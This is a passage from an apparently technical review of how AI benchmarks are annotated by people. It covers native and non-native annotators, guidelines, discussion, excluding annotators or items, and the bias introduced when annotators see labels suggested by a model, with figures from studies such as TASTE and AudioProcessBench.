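- entailment, deciding whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or leaves it open
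- named entity recognition, marking the names of people, places and the like
- reading comprehension, finding the answer to a question in a passage

Each learner did two of the tasks, labelling 120 items for each over six days. Half of the learners could use a dictionary, and the other half saw a machine translation beside the original text.

| | Correct out of 10 | Agreement (pairwise F1) | Minutes per 10 items |
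|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 8.53 | 0.77 | 4.07 |
| Learners with a dictionary | 7.72 | 0.70 | 6.92 |
| Learners with a translation | 7.31 | 0.67 | 6.49 |

Pairwise F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely one annotator's labels match another's, without correcting for chance. As a group, the learners got about one more item in ten wrong than the native speakers and took about 64% longer.

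Majority voting narrowed the gap between native speakers and learners. Yoo and colleagues report an average across tasks and languages of 19 wrong labels out of 120 for native speakers and 21.5 for learners. (Their detailed counts for native speakers average 19.5.) This comparison slightly favors the learners, because their figure apparently combines six votes per item and the native speakers' figure only three. The three learners with dictionaries averaged about 22 wrong labels and the three with translations about 23, which is still close to the native speakers' average.

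The learners also earned more. The published hourly wages and session times imply that a learner received about 5,000 won per session and a native speaker about 1,250. Mason and Watts' experiments suggest that a higher flat rate does little to improve accuracy, so the difference may not have mattered, but it is awkward in a study of annotation quality.

Entailment is the task most similar to judging a reasoning step, because the annotator decides what follows from a statement. Reading comprehension is somewhat relevant, since the reader has to connect a question with the right part of a passage. Sentiment analysis and finding names have little to do with checking an argument. None of the tasks involved a solution with several steps, where misreading step 2 can lead an annotator to misjudge step 6.

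The results by level show how differently the tasks behave. The figures are correct labels out of ten.

| Task | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6.96 | 8.26 | 8.43 | 9.00 |
| Entailment | 6.96 | 6.38 | 6.64 | 7.59 |
| Named entities | 7.98 | 8.48 | 7.75 | 8.99 |
| Reading comprehension | 6.56 | 7.88 | 7.71 | 8.51 |

Intermediate learners did much better than basic learners on sentiment and reading comprehension, but basic learners had the best entailment score of the three groups. Each of the learners' figures comes from only six people, which is too few to conclude that weak readers are better at inference. Still, something other than proficiency seems to have limited the scores.

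The majority votes on entailment are stranger still. These are the wrong labels out of 120:

| | English | Korean | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 35 | 38 | 10 |
| Learners | 31 | 21 | 28 |

The learners' majority labels were closer to the reference labels than the native speakers' were in English and Korean, but much further away in Indonesian. Each language had three native speakers, so one person's unusual standard can change the result a lot. Yoo and colleagues report that their native annotators agreed poorly with each other on entailment in English and Korean. They attribute the learners' failures to ambiguity in the task.

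In this experiment, a label is "wrong" if it differs from the one in an existing dataset, which earlier annotators chose by majority vote. Native speakers' labels differed from it in 35 of 120 cases, probably at least partly because of problems with the items or the reference labels. In both English and Korean, learners agreed with each other most on entailment (0.84 and 0.85), but it was also the task on which they were correct least often. They seem to have shared interpretations that differed from the reference labels.

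### Proficient annotators who still disagree

In a November 2026 study by Riedler and colleagues, almost all of the 21 annotators were non-native English speakers. Seven were native speakers of Italian, five of German and one of both. The other eight had various backgrounds, such as Arabic, Bengali or a mixed upbringing in English and Asante Twi. On average they had started learning English before the age of eight. Nobody rated their own reading below 5 out of 6, and everyone could look up unfamiliar words.

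The annotators judged 225 entailment items, all labelled "neutral" in an earlier dataset. Five people labelled each item, gave a reason and rated their confidence. Later, the same five people judged each item again with a photograph in place of the first sentence.

| Votes among the five annotators | With text | With a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 105 | 92 |
| Four to one | 68 | 68 |
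| Three to two | 39 | 46 |
| No more than three agree, and all three labels appear | 13 | 19 |

These votes imply that two annotators picked at random would agree on about 73% of the text items and 69% of the photograph items. If trouble with the English of the first sentence had caused most of the disagreement, replacing that sentence with a photograph should have reduced it, but it did not. This is weak evidence against a language problem, since the second sentence was still in English and a photograph can cause other disagreements. For one item, the text mentioned a man, a gun and a dog, and all five annotators agreed that this left open whether a hunter was posing with his dog. When they saw the photograph, they split three ways, partly over whether a man who is shooting can also be posing.

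The written reasons also suggest that vocabulary was seldom the problem in the items the paper discusses. When the text described a dog playing with a football, two annotators decided that the dog must be happy and three answered that nobody could know. Native speakers could easily split the same way. Confidence was fairly high even on contested items, averaging 4.7 out of 6 on text items that split three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous ones. Annotators struggling with the language would probably have been less confident, although readers don't always know when they have misunderstood a sentence.

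The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it shows that proficient readers disagree a good deal about inference, but not whether native speakers would disagree less. Riedler and colleagues suggest adding such a group in future work. The items also came from a set chosen because a photograph was likely to change the answer, so the rates of disagreement may not apply to ordinary entailment items, let alone to proofs.

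### Native speakers revise translated labels

For *Pushback in a Haystack*, published in October 2026, two native speakers of each of five languages labelled 200 lines from model responses, marking the phrases models use to refute, question, praise or confirm a user's claim. The task is closer to judging the tone of an argument than its logic, and annotators had instructions to ignore factual content that only an expert could assess.

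Training every annotator from scratch would have taken too long, so for German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, the lead annotator first labelled an English machine translation of each line. The native speakers saw these labels and the reasons for them, then added, removed or changed labels on the original text. Sometimes both native speakers overruled the lead annotator. For instance, the lead annotator had labelled words translated as "vivid" and "practical" as praise, but both German speakers did not consider the original words, *bildhafte* and *praxisnah*, to be praise.

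Such cases were uncommon, which could mean that most labels survive translation or that the native speakers deferred to the suggested labels. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.82 in English, where they had no suggested labels. It was 0.80 in German, 0.88 in Chinese, 0.87 in Hindi and 0.89 in Yoruba. Two annotators who start from the same labels will agree wherever neither makes a change, so the higher figures are not evidence that the task was easier in those languages. Labelling some lines without suggestions would have shown how much of the agreement came from the shared starting point.

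The native speakers also helped before any labelling began. The study took its false statements from a multilingual set of exam questions that its publisher described as professionally translated. Hindi speakers on the team thought the Hindi version looked like old machine translation and found ungrammatical sentences in it. They then compared three versions of 50 items without knowing which was which. A new machine translation received 45% of the votes and a machine-edited version of the original received 38%, leaving about 17% for the original. A logic question with broken grammar may have no correct answer, and a fluent reader is much more likely to notice this.

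Yoo and colleagues' study of language learners gives another reason to show annotators the original text. Learners of English did better with machine translations than with dictionaries, but learners of Korean and Indonesian did worse, and those who used translations for the entailment task complained that translation errors made it harder.

### Who writes the prompts

The language background of question writers could also affect a benchmark, if models answer non-native English less well. In June 2024, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues tested this in *Native Design Bias* with 12,519 prompts by 124 writers. The writers received a task and the answer the model should give, and wrote the missing part of the prompt in their own words. Five models then answered the prompts.

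On questions with an objectively correct answer, the differences were small. GPT-4o scored 94% on prompts from native speakers and 93% on prompts from non-native speakers. The gap grew to about two points between "Western native" speakers, who had learned English from native speakers from countries such as the United States or Britain, and everyone else. This comparison is useful because, unlike a first-language filter, it separates dialect from being a native speaker.

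The gap was larger and reversed on the one subjective task, which involved the ratings behind food reviews. GPT-4o scored 77% on reviews by native speakers and 84% on reviews by non-native speakers. When it misjudged a native speaker's review, it usually rated the review as more positive than the writer intended. Native speakers may leave more unsaid, and a benchmark that only they write could be harder in ways that have nothing to do with reasoning.

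The largest effect came from telling a model who had written the prompt. Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 87% on non-native speakers' prompts when told that the writers were native speakers, but 63% when told that they were non-native. One cause was that it answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. Its score on native speakers' prompts fell by almost as much when the researchers described the writers as non-native. The writers' English was therefore not the cause, and a benchmark can avoid the problem by leaving out the description.

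All five models are now old, and the study shows little about weaker English because most of the writers rated their English at the top two levels of the European scale. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, September 2026) covers a wider range of fluency and 34 newer open models. The researchers had a language model translate real Chinese prompts into English at set levels of quality, from very poor to excellent, on five dimensions, including vocabulary, organisation and spelling. A one-level improvement on a dimension raised the quality of responses by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while a tenfold increase in model size raised it by about 0.21 points.

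Some of that effect probably has little to do with language. Content was one of the two most influential dimensions, and the instructions for its lowest level asked for vague ideas, which get worse answers even in perfect English. The prompts were also all for writing tasks such as editing and fiction, so the results don't carry over directly to problems with a single correct answer. For translation prompts, *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that spelling errors lowered quality but phrasing errors did not, and that the choice of prompt mattered more than either.

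A reasoning benchmark should have someone edit its questions for clarity, whoever wrote them. It is unclear how much non-native wording affects current models on multi-step problems, because neither of the newer studies tested this.

### What a native-only rule gains and costs

Requiring native speakers probably gains very little for arithmetic. An annotator who can follow "subtract 7 from both sides" has nearly all the English she needs, and subject knowledge matters much more. Word problems need more care because phrases like "three times fewer" confuse people, but a short test of such phrases would screen annotators better than a question about first language. Turning away mathematicians who read and write papers in English every day would be a serious loss. This judgement is based on the nature of the task, since none of these studies compared native and non-native annotators on arithmetic.

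The evidence for preferring native speakers is more mixed for logic. In Yoo and colleagues' experiment, native speakers got about one more entailment item in ten right than learners did, but their majority votes were worse in two of the three languages. Many of the hard items, such as "all the pupils did not pass", are ambiguous for everyone. A team would do better to require strong reading skills, include quantifiers and negation in the qualification test, and rewrite ambiguous items. Basic learners did well on short entailment items but are a poor choice for long solutions.

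The case for using native speakers, or people with a comparable command of the language, is strongest when annotators judge argument quality. They have to notice whether "arguably" weakens a claim or whether a compliment is sarcastic, and the German speakers' corrections show how easily translation loses these distinctions. But James warns that similar people can agree because they share assumptions. A mixed panel may therefore agree less and still give a better picture of how readers take the argument.

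Annotators of culturally specific questions need to be familiar with the place or community. A native Spanish speaker from Madrid may not know how Mexican schools grade exams, while an immigrant who teaches in Mexico City will. For these questions, selecting annotators by country or personal experience is more useful than selecting them by first language, and it works best combined with a reading test. Requiring native speakers becomes very costly in languages that have few of them. Yoo and colleagues note that Irish has about 73,000 native speakers who use it daily and more than a million learners.

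A team could test how much language matters for reasoning traces by writing each flawed solution in both plain and idiomatic English, with the same error in each version. Native and non-native annotators with equal training in the subject would each see one version. If non-native annotators missed more errors than native annotators only in the idiomatic version, language would be the cause, and the team could fix most of the problem by editing the solutions. If they missed more in both versions, the groups would probably differ in something other than their command of idiom.

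## Training, discussion and the exclusion of annotators

After choosing annotators by subject and language, a team still has to get them to apply the same standard. Guidelines, practice, discussion and the removal of people or items can all raise agreement. They also raise accuracy if annotators learn to notice more of what is in an item, but not if annotators only learn to predict each other's answers. A higher agreement figure doesn't show which of these has happened.

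### Guidelines and worked examples

Guidelines improve accuracy most obviously when annotators would otherwise answer the wrong question. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) asked crowdworkers how long a tweet's author would stay in the city attached to the tweet, but some estimated the stay at the particular spot in the tweet instead. The human label for a tweet about buying supplies for a church's holiday Bible school was "0–24 hours", which is reasonable for a visit to the church, but the author probably lived in the town. A worked example of such a tweet might have prevented the mistake. Without one, the crowdworkers could all have misread the question in the same way and agreed perfectly.

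Researchers who judge something as open-ended as a research idea need much longer guidelines. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark of how well language models judge AI safety research proposals. Its guidelines for human annotators tie each score to a type of author. A proposal gets 1 if it resembles typical language model output, 3 if a research trainee might suggest it over lunch, and 5 if it could come from a full-time alignment researcher. A worked example reconstructs the proposal behind a well-known paper and explains that it would have deserved a 5 in December 2024. The guidelines also settle some predictable disputes. Annotators should penalise an idea that a widely read paper has already covered, but not one that names the wrong dataset, because that is easy to fix.

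A more questionable instruction asks annotators to focus on areas where they can form preferences "that an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". This discourages guesses outside their expertise, but it could also discourage well-founded minority opinions.

Good guidelines were not enough for this task. Even with these guidelines, researchers who worked alone agreed with each other on 53% of preferences between two proposals, when chance would give 50%.

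Baig and colleagues tested the guidelines on models but not on people. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, matched 46% of the benchmark's labels without the guidelines and 60% with them. When examples of the researchers' own scores and comments were added, it matched 59%. For Opus 5, another Anthropic model, the figures were 46%, 51% and 41%. With only 92 pairs of proposals, most of these differences could be due to chance. But the models' explanations suggest why examples might do harm. Models often looked up which techniques a particular researcher liked and predicted scores from that. Human annotators could also learn to imitate the superficial features of worked examples, and two annotators who imitate the same features will agree.

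### Qualification tests and practice rounds

A qualification test misjudges some applicants. For OMIBench, applicants had to match the expert key on 80% of 30 items. Someone who would match the key on 85% of items in the long run passes a test like this about 85% of the time. Someone at 75% passes about 35% of the time, or 58% if the team allows a second attempt with new items. A longer test separates applicants better but takes more of their time, which many employers don't pay for.

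If the test for applicants includes disputed items, its answer key can exclude capable people who apply a different standard. Later agreement is then higher partly because the team turned away people who would have disagreed. Asking applicants to explain their answers helps, since a reviewer can then pass someone who had a good reason to depart from the key.

Practice rounds have a similar problem when one person gives all the feedback. For *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) collected safe and unsafe requests to chatbots in ten African languages. Three native speakers per language received training with videos and written guidelines, then completed trial tasks. A coordinator for each language oversaw recruitment, reviewed the trials, guided the annotation and took part in the vote on each request's safety category. A coordinator can correct a misunderstanding before it spoils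 hundreds of labels, but the three annotators may agree because they have learned the coordinator's view of borderline cases.

All the annotators went through this training, so the project doesn't show how much difference it made. To find out, a team could give half of its recruits the training and the other half only the written guidelines, then compare how accurately the two groups judge items with known faults. Comparing agreement within each group would not be enough, because training might raise agreement without making the judgments more accurate.

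### Discussion between two researchers

*TASTE* shows in detail how discussion changes labels. Baig and colleagues took 45 research questions and had a model write three proposals for each. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four to each question. Each researcher first scored the proposals alone, spending about six minutes on each, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements for about four minutes per proposal, and each researcher revised their own scores.

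Partners did not have to agree. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step that others could build on, while her partner found it unoriginal. She softened her view slightly, he said he respected her preference, and both kept their original rankings.

The *TASTE* team measured agreement between the two pairs, never between partners, so no researcher had discussed the proposals with the people whose scores were compared with hers. Partners who have just talked will give more similar scores whether or not they have learned anything. In LSR-Ben, annotators read each other's reasons before deciding again, so the reported agreement may not reflect learning.

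The figures below show how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers at the same stage.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but that comparison combines two changes. Keeping only strong-confidence labels accounts for six points of the rise, and discussion accounts for the other nine. Without the confidence filter, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion, so discussion did not make the researchers' preferences more alike overall.

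A likely explanation is that discussion helped researchers learn which of their opinions they could safely be confident about. Someone who discovers that a colleague has a serious objection may keep her preference but lower her confidence. Among proposals written for different questions, the number of comparisons with strong confidence and a score difference of at least two points fell from 270 to 135 after discussion, while agreement on them rose from 59% to 79%. This suggests that discussion removed many confident preferences that other researchers would not have shared.

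The evidence for the smaller effect in the table is weak. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the 59% comes from 70. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that researcher's agreement was only about two points above the level for all their solo preferences. The team also tried averaging each researcher's first score with their partner's instead of using discussion. That gave 57%, so discussion probably did more than cancel out random errors, though this figure comes from only 44 comparisons.

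Some disagreements are much easier to resolve through discussion than others. A language model sorted summaries of 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A short conversation can settle most of these, which should make the labels more accurate. Another 23% came from different expectations about what an experiment would find, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. If two researchers settle a disagreement of either of these kinds in four minutes, one of them has probably given way without being persuaded.

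### How TASTE arrived at 77%

To turn the scores into a benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher reported strong confidence after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the reference label. The two-point rule raised agreement from 64% to 79% for proposals written for different questions and from 68% to 83% for proposals written for the same question, though it left only 18 comparisons in the same-question group.

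This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them and another in 36. A model that rated those two proposals correctly would have scored well even with little ability to judge the others. The team therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The limit also reduced the influence of one researcher, whose share of the labels fell from 110 of 166 to 38 of 92.

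Estimated agreement is 77%, based on 85 of the 92 pairs and excluding seven that ended in ties. The estimate depends somewhat on which pairs the team removed to meet the limit. When the team made some of those removals at random instead, it ranged from 70% to 82%. Without the four most common proposals, 52 pairs remain, and agreement on them is about 70%.

Baig and colleagues also report 83% agreement on 50 of the 92 pairs, which is separate from the 83% for 18 comparisons above. This estimate differs from the 77% because most of the pairs combine proposals from different questions, and often nobody in the opposing pairs had scored both. The team calculated the 77% using one person's score for the first proposal and, where necessary, another person's score for the second. The 83% covers only the pairs where a single researcher had scored both proposals, which is the more usual way to measure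 agreement.

Combining two people's scores adds errors because some people are more generous than others. Suppose Ana would score the better proposal 3 and the weaker one 2, while Ben would score them 5 and 4. They agree about which is better. But if the estimate takes Ana's 3 for the better proposal and Ben's 4 for the weaker one, the pair counts as a disagreement with the label. The team thinks this makes 77% slightly too low. The 50 pairs may also be easier than the other 42, and with so few pairs the gap between 77% and 83% could be chance.

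The 77% figure may also be slightly too high. The team checked the confidence and score rules by their effect on agreement, then estimated the benchmark's agreement from the same researchers' scores. Rules that worked partly by luck will look better on those scores than on new ones. Scores from a new group of researchers would give a less biased estimate.

Still, the method is much better than deleting every pair on which people disagreed. The rules use only the scores and confidence of the researcher who supplies the label, so disagreement from the other researchers doesn't remove a pair. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers' comparisons went against the label, and those pairs stayed in the benchmark.

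### The models' scores and a disputed comparison

Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The most recent of the 19 models, Opus 5, scored 51%.

The researchers' instructions were to judge a proposal's content and ignore how well it answered the research question. The models had the same instructions but often took this into account anyway. When it could see the question, Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on pairs of proposals for different questions, but only 31% on pairs for the same question. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models by 17 points on same-question pairs, although there were only 18 such pairs. A model can therefore score below 50% because it consistently applies a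 different standard, rather than because it is unable to judge.

Critics objected to the conclusion that models perform worse than human researchers, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and revised their scores while each model worked alone. The team replied that raising a model's reasoning effort is the natural way to let it think more, and that a capable reasoning model should use that effort better than a scripted imitation of a discussion would. It accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

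The reply is only partly convincing. Fable 5 improved with more effort, from 48% to 60%, but it was the only model to improve in both formats the team tried. The researchers also needed the discussion. Under the same confidence and score rules, their labels before discussion agreed only 59% of the time on proposals for different questions and 46% on proposals for the same question. Neither figure is higher than Fable 5's 60%, although they aren't directly comparable with it because the undiscussed labels were less reliable. A fairer test would compare each researcher's first, solo preferences with the other pair's final labels, which is much closer to what the models had to do.

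A low score on *TASTE* also does not mean that models have poor research judgement in general. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) scored models by the results of experiments they designed, not by whether annotators liked the designs. On eight AI research tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best of the human experts' attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing which problem to work on, but where researchers can measure results, they don't have to treat a colleague's preference as the correct answer.

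### Asking annotators to look again

Discussion gives annotators new information about an item. Azime and colleagues did something simpler when annotators for a language had relatively low agreement. They told the annotators about the low agreement and asked them to review their labels carefully, but did not tell them which items were in dispute.

Agreement after this review was almost perfect. Averaged over the ten languages, Fleiss' kappa was 0.985 for whether a request was safe and 0.977 for which of ten safety categories it belonged to. The lowest category kappa was 0.924, for Oromo. The agreement table gives only final figures, so readers can't tell how much the review raised agreement or which languages needed it most.

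Withholding the disputed items was a sensible precaution. An annotator who sees which items she was outvoted on can simply change those answers to match the majority. Without the list, she has to reread everything and will probably correct some real mistakes.

But the annotator also knows that the team wants more agreement, and she can often guess which of her labels were unusual. One request, for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency, is labelled "Criminal Activity & Exploitation", but an annotator might reasonably have chosen "Ethical & Moral Risk", which covers deception. If she switches to the first category because she expects the others to have chosen it, agreement goes up without any gain in accuracy.

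The final figures are consistent with this suspicion. For Wolof, the three annotators agreed unanimously on the category of essentially all of about 2,000 requests, even though the guidelines allow for a request to fit several categories. The requests may have been easy to classify because a model wrote them for scenarios based on particular categories. The review may also have pushed annotators towards the obvious choice. To test this, an outside expert could compare the old and new labels for a sample of the changed cases without knowing which came first. If the expert preferred the new labels, the review improved accuracy, but if the expert preferred old and new about equally, it mostly produced conformity.

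### Adjudication with and without new evidence

Adjudication ends a disagreement even if the final label is wrong, so it helps to know what resources the adjudicator had that the annotators lacked. A third annotator with the same guidelines and the same few minutes only adds another vote, while an adjudicator who looks up the relevant facts can correct a mistake that all three annotators share.

In a study by Azime and colleagues, annotators rated whether the scenarios behind the requests were plausible in their country. Most groups accepted nearly all of them, but only 85% of the Wolof annotators' ratings were favourable. The team discussed disagreements with the annotators and searched for reports of the events. It found Facebook posts and news articles about some situations that the annotators had considered too unlikely. For a disputed step in a proof, the equivalent would be to find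 the cited theorem or construct a counterexample.

Outside evidence can settle whether a theorem exists, but not whether a proof has to cite it. When an adjudicator decides a question that evidence cannot settle, the team should add the decision to the guidelines so that later annotators can follow it and people outside the team can see the rule behind the reference labels.

### Removing annotators who disagree

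Annotators who click at random or fail basic checks add only noise, and removing them improves both agreement and accuracy. It is much riskier to remove annotators because they disagree with the rest.

Suppose five annotators check 100 steps. Five steps contain obvious errors that everyone marks, and 15 contain subtle errors that only Ana and Ben mark. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.54. The team wants at least 0.6, so it drops the annotator who agrees least with the others. Ana and Ben are tied, and the team drops Ana first. Alpha is then 0.53, so the team drops Ben too, and alpha rises to 1.00. The majority label missed the subtle errors even before the team dropped anyone, but the low alpha was then a sign that something was wrong.

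Yu and colleagues used a more sophisticated version of this procedure for their tweets. They collected five labels per tweet and estimated each crowdworker's competence with MACE, a statistical model that uses only the labels to distinguish answering from guessing. If alpha for a batch was below 0.6, they deleted all the labels from the least competent worker and recalculated, repeating this until alpha reached 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68. The procedure guaranteed an alpha of at least 0.6, so this result is hardly evidence that the task was clear or that new workers would agree.

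The team discarded about 30% of the crowdsourced labels because workers had failed checks or seemed to click at random. After all the filtering, an average of 2.5 labels per tweet remained.

The remaining workers may also have shared a mistake. The team compared the workers' combined labels with a separate set from language models. The two sets matched on only 36% of tweets, less than the 46% expected by chance given their label frequencies. For 32% of tweets, the workers' label was a stay of under 24 hours and the models' was more than 30 days. The models could be wrong about many of these, but the same pattern would appear if workers estimated the time at a shop or a church rather than in the city. If most workers misread the question that way, the procedure would have tended to remove those who read it correctly.

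Teams can also select annotators for agreement before the main work begins. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) studied whether the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts, as it does in "I own cats and dogs" but not in "It's raining cats and dogs". In a pilot, six graduate students rated the first 101 phrases on a three-point scale. The researchers then kept the three who agreed most with each other and were willing to continue. Alpha for these three was 0.575 in the pilot and 0.663 in the full study of 1,001 phrases.

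Six people form 20 possible groups of three, so the best group in a pilot will look good partly by luck. If luck were the only reason, agreement would have fallen in the full study. It rose, so these three probably had similar standards or developed them with practice. The figure doesn't measure how far other English speakers share those standards. The three students who left might have had an equally defensible idea of when a phrase's meaning follows from its parts. An alpha for all six over the same 101 phrases would have been a better measure of how widely people agree about this.

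### Removing items

Removing unclear items also raises agreement, but it harms accuracy less, because a question with no settled answer makes a poor benchmark item. Yu and colleagues discarded tweets when the workers' and models' labels conflicted and nobody could tell whether the author was a tourist or a resident. That is a good reason to remove an item. Disagreement alone is a weaker reason, since the item may be hard but have a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues probably lost some of the subtlest errors when they discarded disputed solutions.

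Studies can also exclude whole batches of annotations. For another 24 research questions, Baig and colleagues used a slightly different method to write the proposals and had only four of the ten researchers score them. Agreement was much lower, so they judged the data to be of lower quality and left it out. The new method may well have produced worse proposals, but researchers may instead agree less about some kinds of research than others. In that case, the 77% figure applies only to the kinds on which they agree more. The team disclosed the extra batch and offers it on request.

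### Agreement before and after each step

A single final figure does not show the effects of these decisions, so a team should report agreement before and after every step, for the same items where possible, along with the number of labels each step changed or removed. Without the *TASTE* table's column for labels before discussion and its row for all confidence levels, for example, readers would conclude that discussion had made researchers agree more overall, when it had done so only for the opinions they were still sure of. A first-round kappa from Azime and colleagues would similarly show whether the review corrected a few mistakes or changed a large share of the labels.

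Agreement measured before any training, discussion or exclusion is the best guide to how a new annotator with the same guidelines would label the items. Agreement measured after these steps describes the finished labels. Both are useful, but a team that compares a model's solo answers with agreement after discussion is using a later figure where the earlier one is needed.

A team that excludes annotators should also recalculate its main result with their labels restored. Schmidt and colleagues, who had external graduates grade search results, tested whether a new measure of search quality matched the annotators' preferences more often than the standard one. Only one of the two measures matched the annotators' preference in 185 comparisons, and it was the new one in 72.4% of them. The figure was 72.3% with the one excluded annotator restored, so the conclusion did not depend on the exclusion.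 So small a change is unsurprising when the team excluded only one person among several dozen. The check would be far more informative for the tweets, where the filters removed a large share of the labels.

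## Labels made with help from language models

Annotators who discuss an item influence one another, and a language model can influence all of them at once. Some teams show annotators a label suggested by a model and have them accept or correct it. Some paid workers paste the item into a chatbot without telling the team and submit the answer as their own. A team that provides the help can measure its effect by having some annotators work without it. If workers don't disclose the help, the team may think it has three independent human labels when two came from the same chatbot.

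### Why a shared suggestion raises agreement

Suppose 20 of 100 steps are wrong. Three annotators work independently, and each finds a random 80% of the wrong steps and never marks a correct step as wrong. The team then shows all three the labels from a model that finds 14 of the wrong steps and marks no correct step as wrong. On each step, an annotator adopts the model's label 90% of the time and otherwise judges the step herself. The last column shows the results if the model finds 19 wrong steps instead of 14.

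| | No suggestions | Model that finds 14 | Model that finds 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps that the majority label catches | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Raw agreement between two annotators | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

With the weaker model, all three annotators tend to miss the same six steps, so a majority vote no longer helps. Raw agreement is 99% with either model, even though the weaker model made the labels worse and the stronger one improved them.

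The labels are also no longer a fair test of the model that suggested them. The weaker model finds 70% of the wrong steps, but it would appear to find 99% if scored against the labels it helped produce.

### An experiment with suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured both effects with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. There were 20 possible labels, such as "Family & Friends" for people who had influenced a decision. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label entered the reference set if at least three gave it.

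A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. One saw them as a line of text, another as a line of text that named AI as the source, and the third as highlights already on the form. The team also tested the plain line of text with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. It then used 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston to repeat the comparison between GPT-4's suggestions and no suggestions.

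The figures below are the average share of GPT-4's labels that the New York workers also gave. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the labels.

| Workers who had to give the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Workers still adopted the suggestions when told they came from AI. They agreed unanimously most often when the labels were already highlighted, so the design of the form also affects agreement.

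The team then scored the same model-generated labels against each set of workers' labels using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that match the workers' with the share of the workers' labels that the model finds. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. On one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

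The assisted labels are not necessarily worse. Workers had 20 labels to consider, and the suggestions may have drawn their attention to some they would have overlooked. They gave the label for basing decisions on data to 4 excerpts without help and to 19 with it, and some of the additions may be right. An expert who didn't know which labels were assisted could have judged which set was more accurate. Even if most of the additions were right, 0.79 would be a poor measure of GPT-4's ability, because workers also adopted some of its mistakes.

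Using one model for suggestions and testing another only partly solves this problem. GPT-4's labels agreed more closely with Llama's (F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels did with those of the unaided workers. Labels biased towards GPT-4 would therefore probably favour Llama as well.

The workers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident with the suggestions but failed the checks of basic understanding about as often as without them.

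Both models are now old, and the task was deliberately subjective. Schroeder and colleagues also note that specialists might resist suggestions more than crowdworkers did. A step in a proof more often has a correct label, but an annotator who can't follow the proof has little basis for rejecting a plausible suggestion.

### How AudioProcessBench was labelled

In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used models to write the first labels and to decide how much human attention each trace would get. The benchmark tests whether models can find errors in reasoning about sound recordings. A typical error is to claim that a dog barks when the recording contains no dog.

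Six models answered questions about recordings, and another model divided their reasoning into steps. After the team filtered out poor traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus each labelled every step as correct or as one of six types of error. The team then sorted the traces by how much these two models agreed.

| Group | The two models' labels | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The same on every step, including the type of error | Two people reviewed a random 200 traces |
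| Low disagreement | Minor differences | Two people labelled every trace, and a third settled disputes |
| High disagreement | Substantial differences | The team inspected the quality of each trace, then followed the same procedure |

If all three reviewers of a disputed trace disagreed, the team discarded it. The finished benchmark has 3,872 traces with 23,497 steps.

The two reviewers of the 200 passed traces agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time and on the type of error more than 85% of the time. Because the 200 were a random sample, these figures are reasonable estimates for the passed group. They don't apply to the other groups, which contain the harder traces, on which the models' outputs differed, and people probably disagree more about those too. For example, if half of all traces had passed and reviewers agreed on 95% of them but 75% of the rest, overall agreement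 would be 85%.

The 95% also measures how often the reviewers agreed with each other. They would count as agreeing even if both rejected the models' label, so a more useful figure would be how often they overturned the models' shared label. That rate matters because passed traces outside the sample apparently kept their labels without human review. The paper also doesn't make clear whether reviewers saw the models' labels. Their instructions don't list these labels among the materials, but the paper describes the work as "annotation review and correction". If reviewers did see the labels, they may have agreed partly because they started from the same suggestion.

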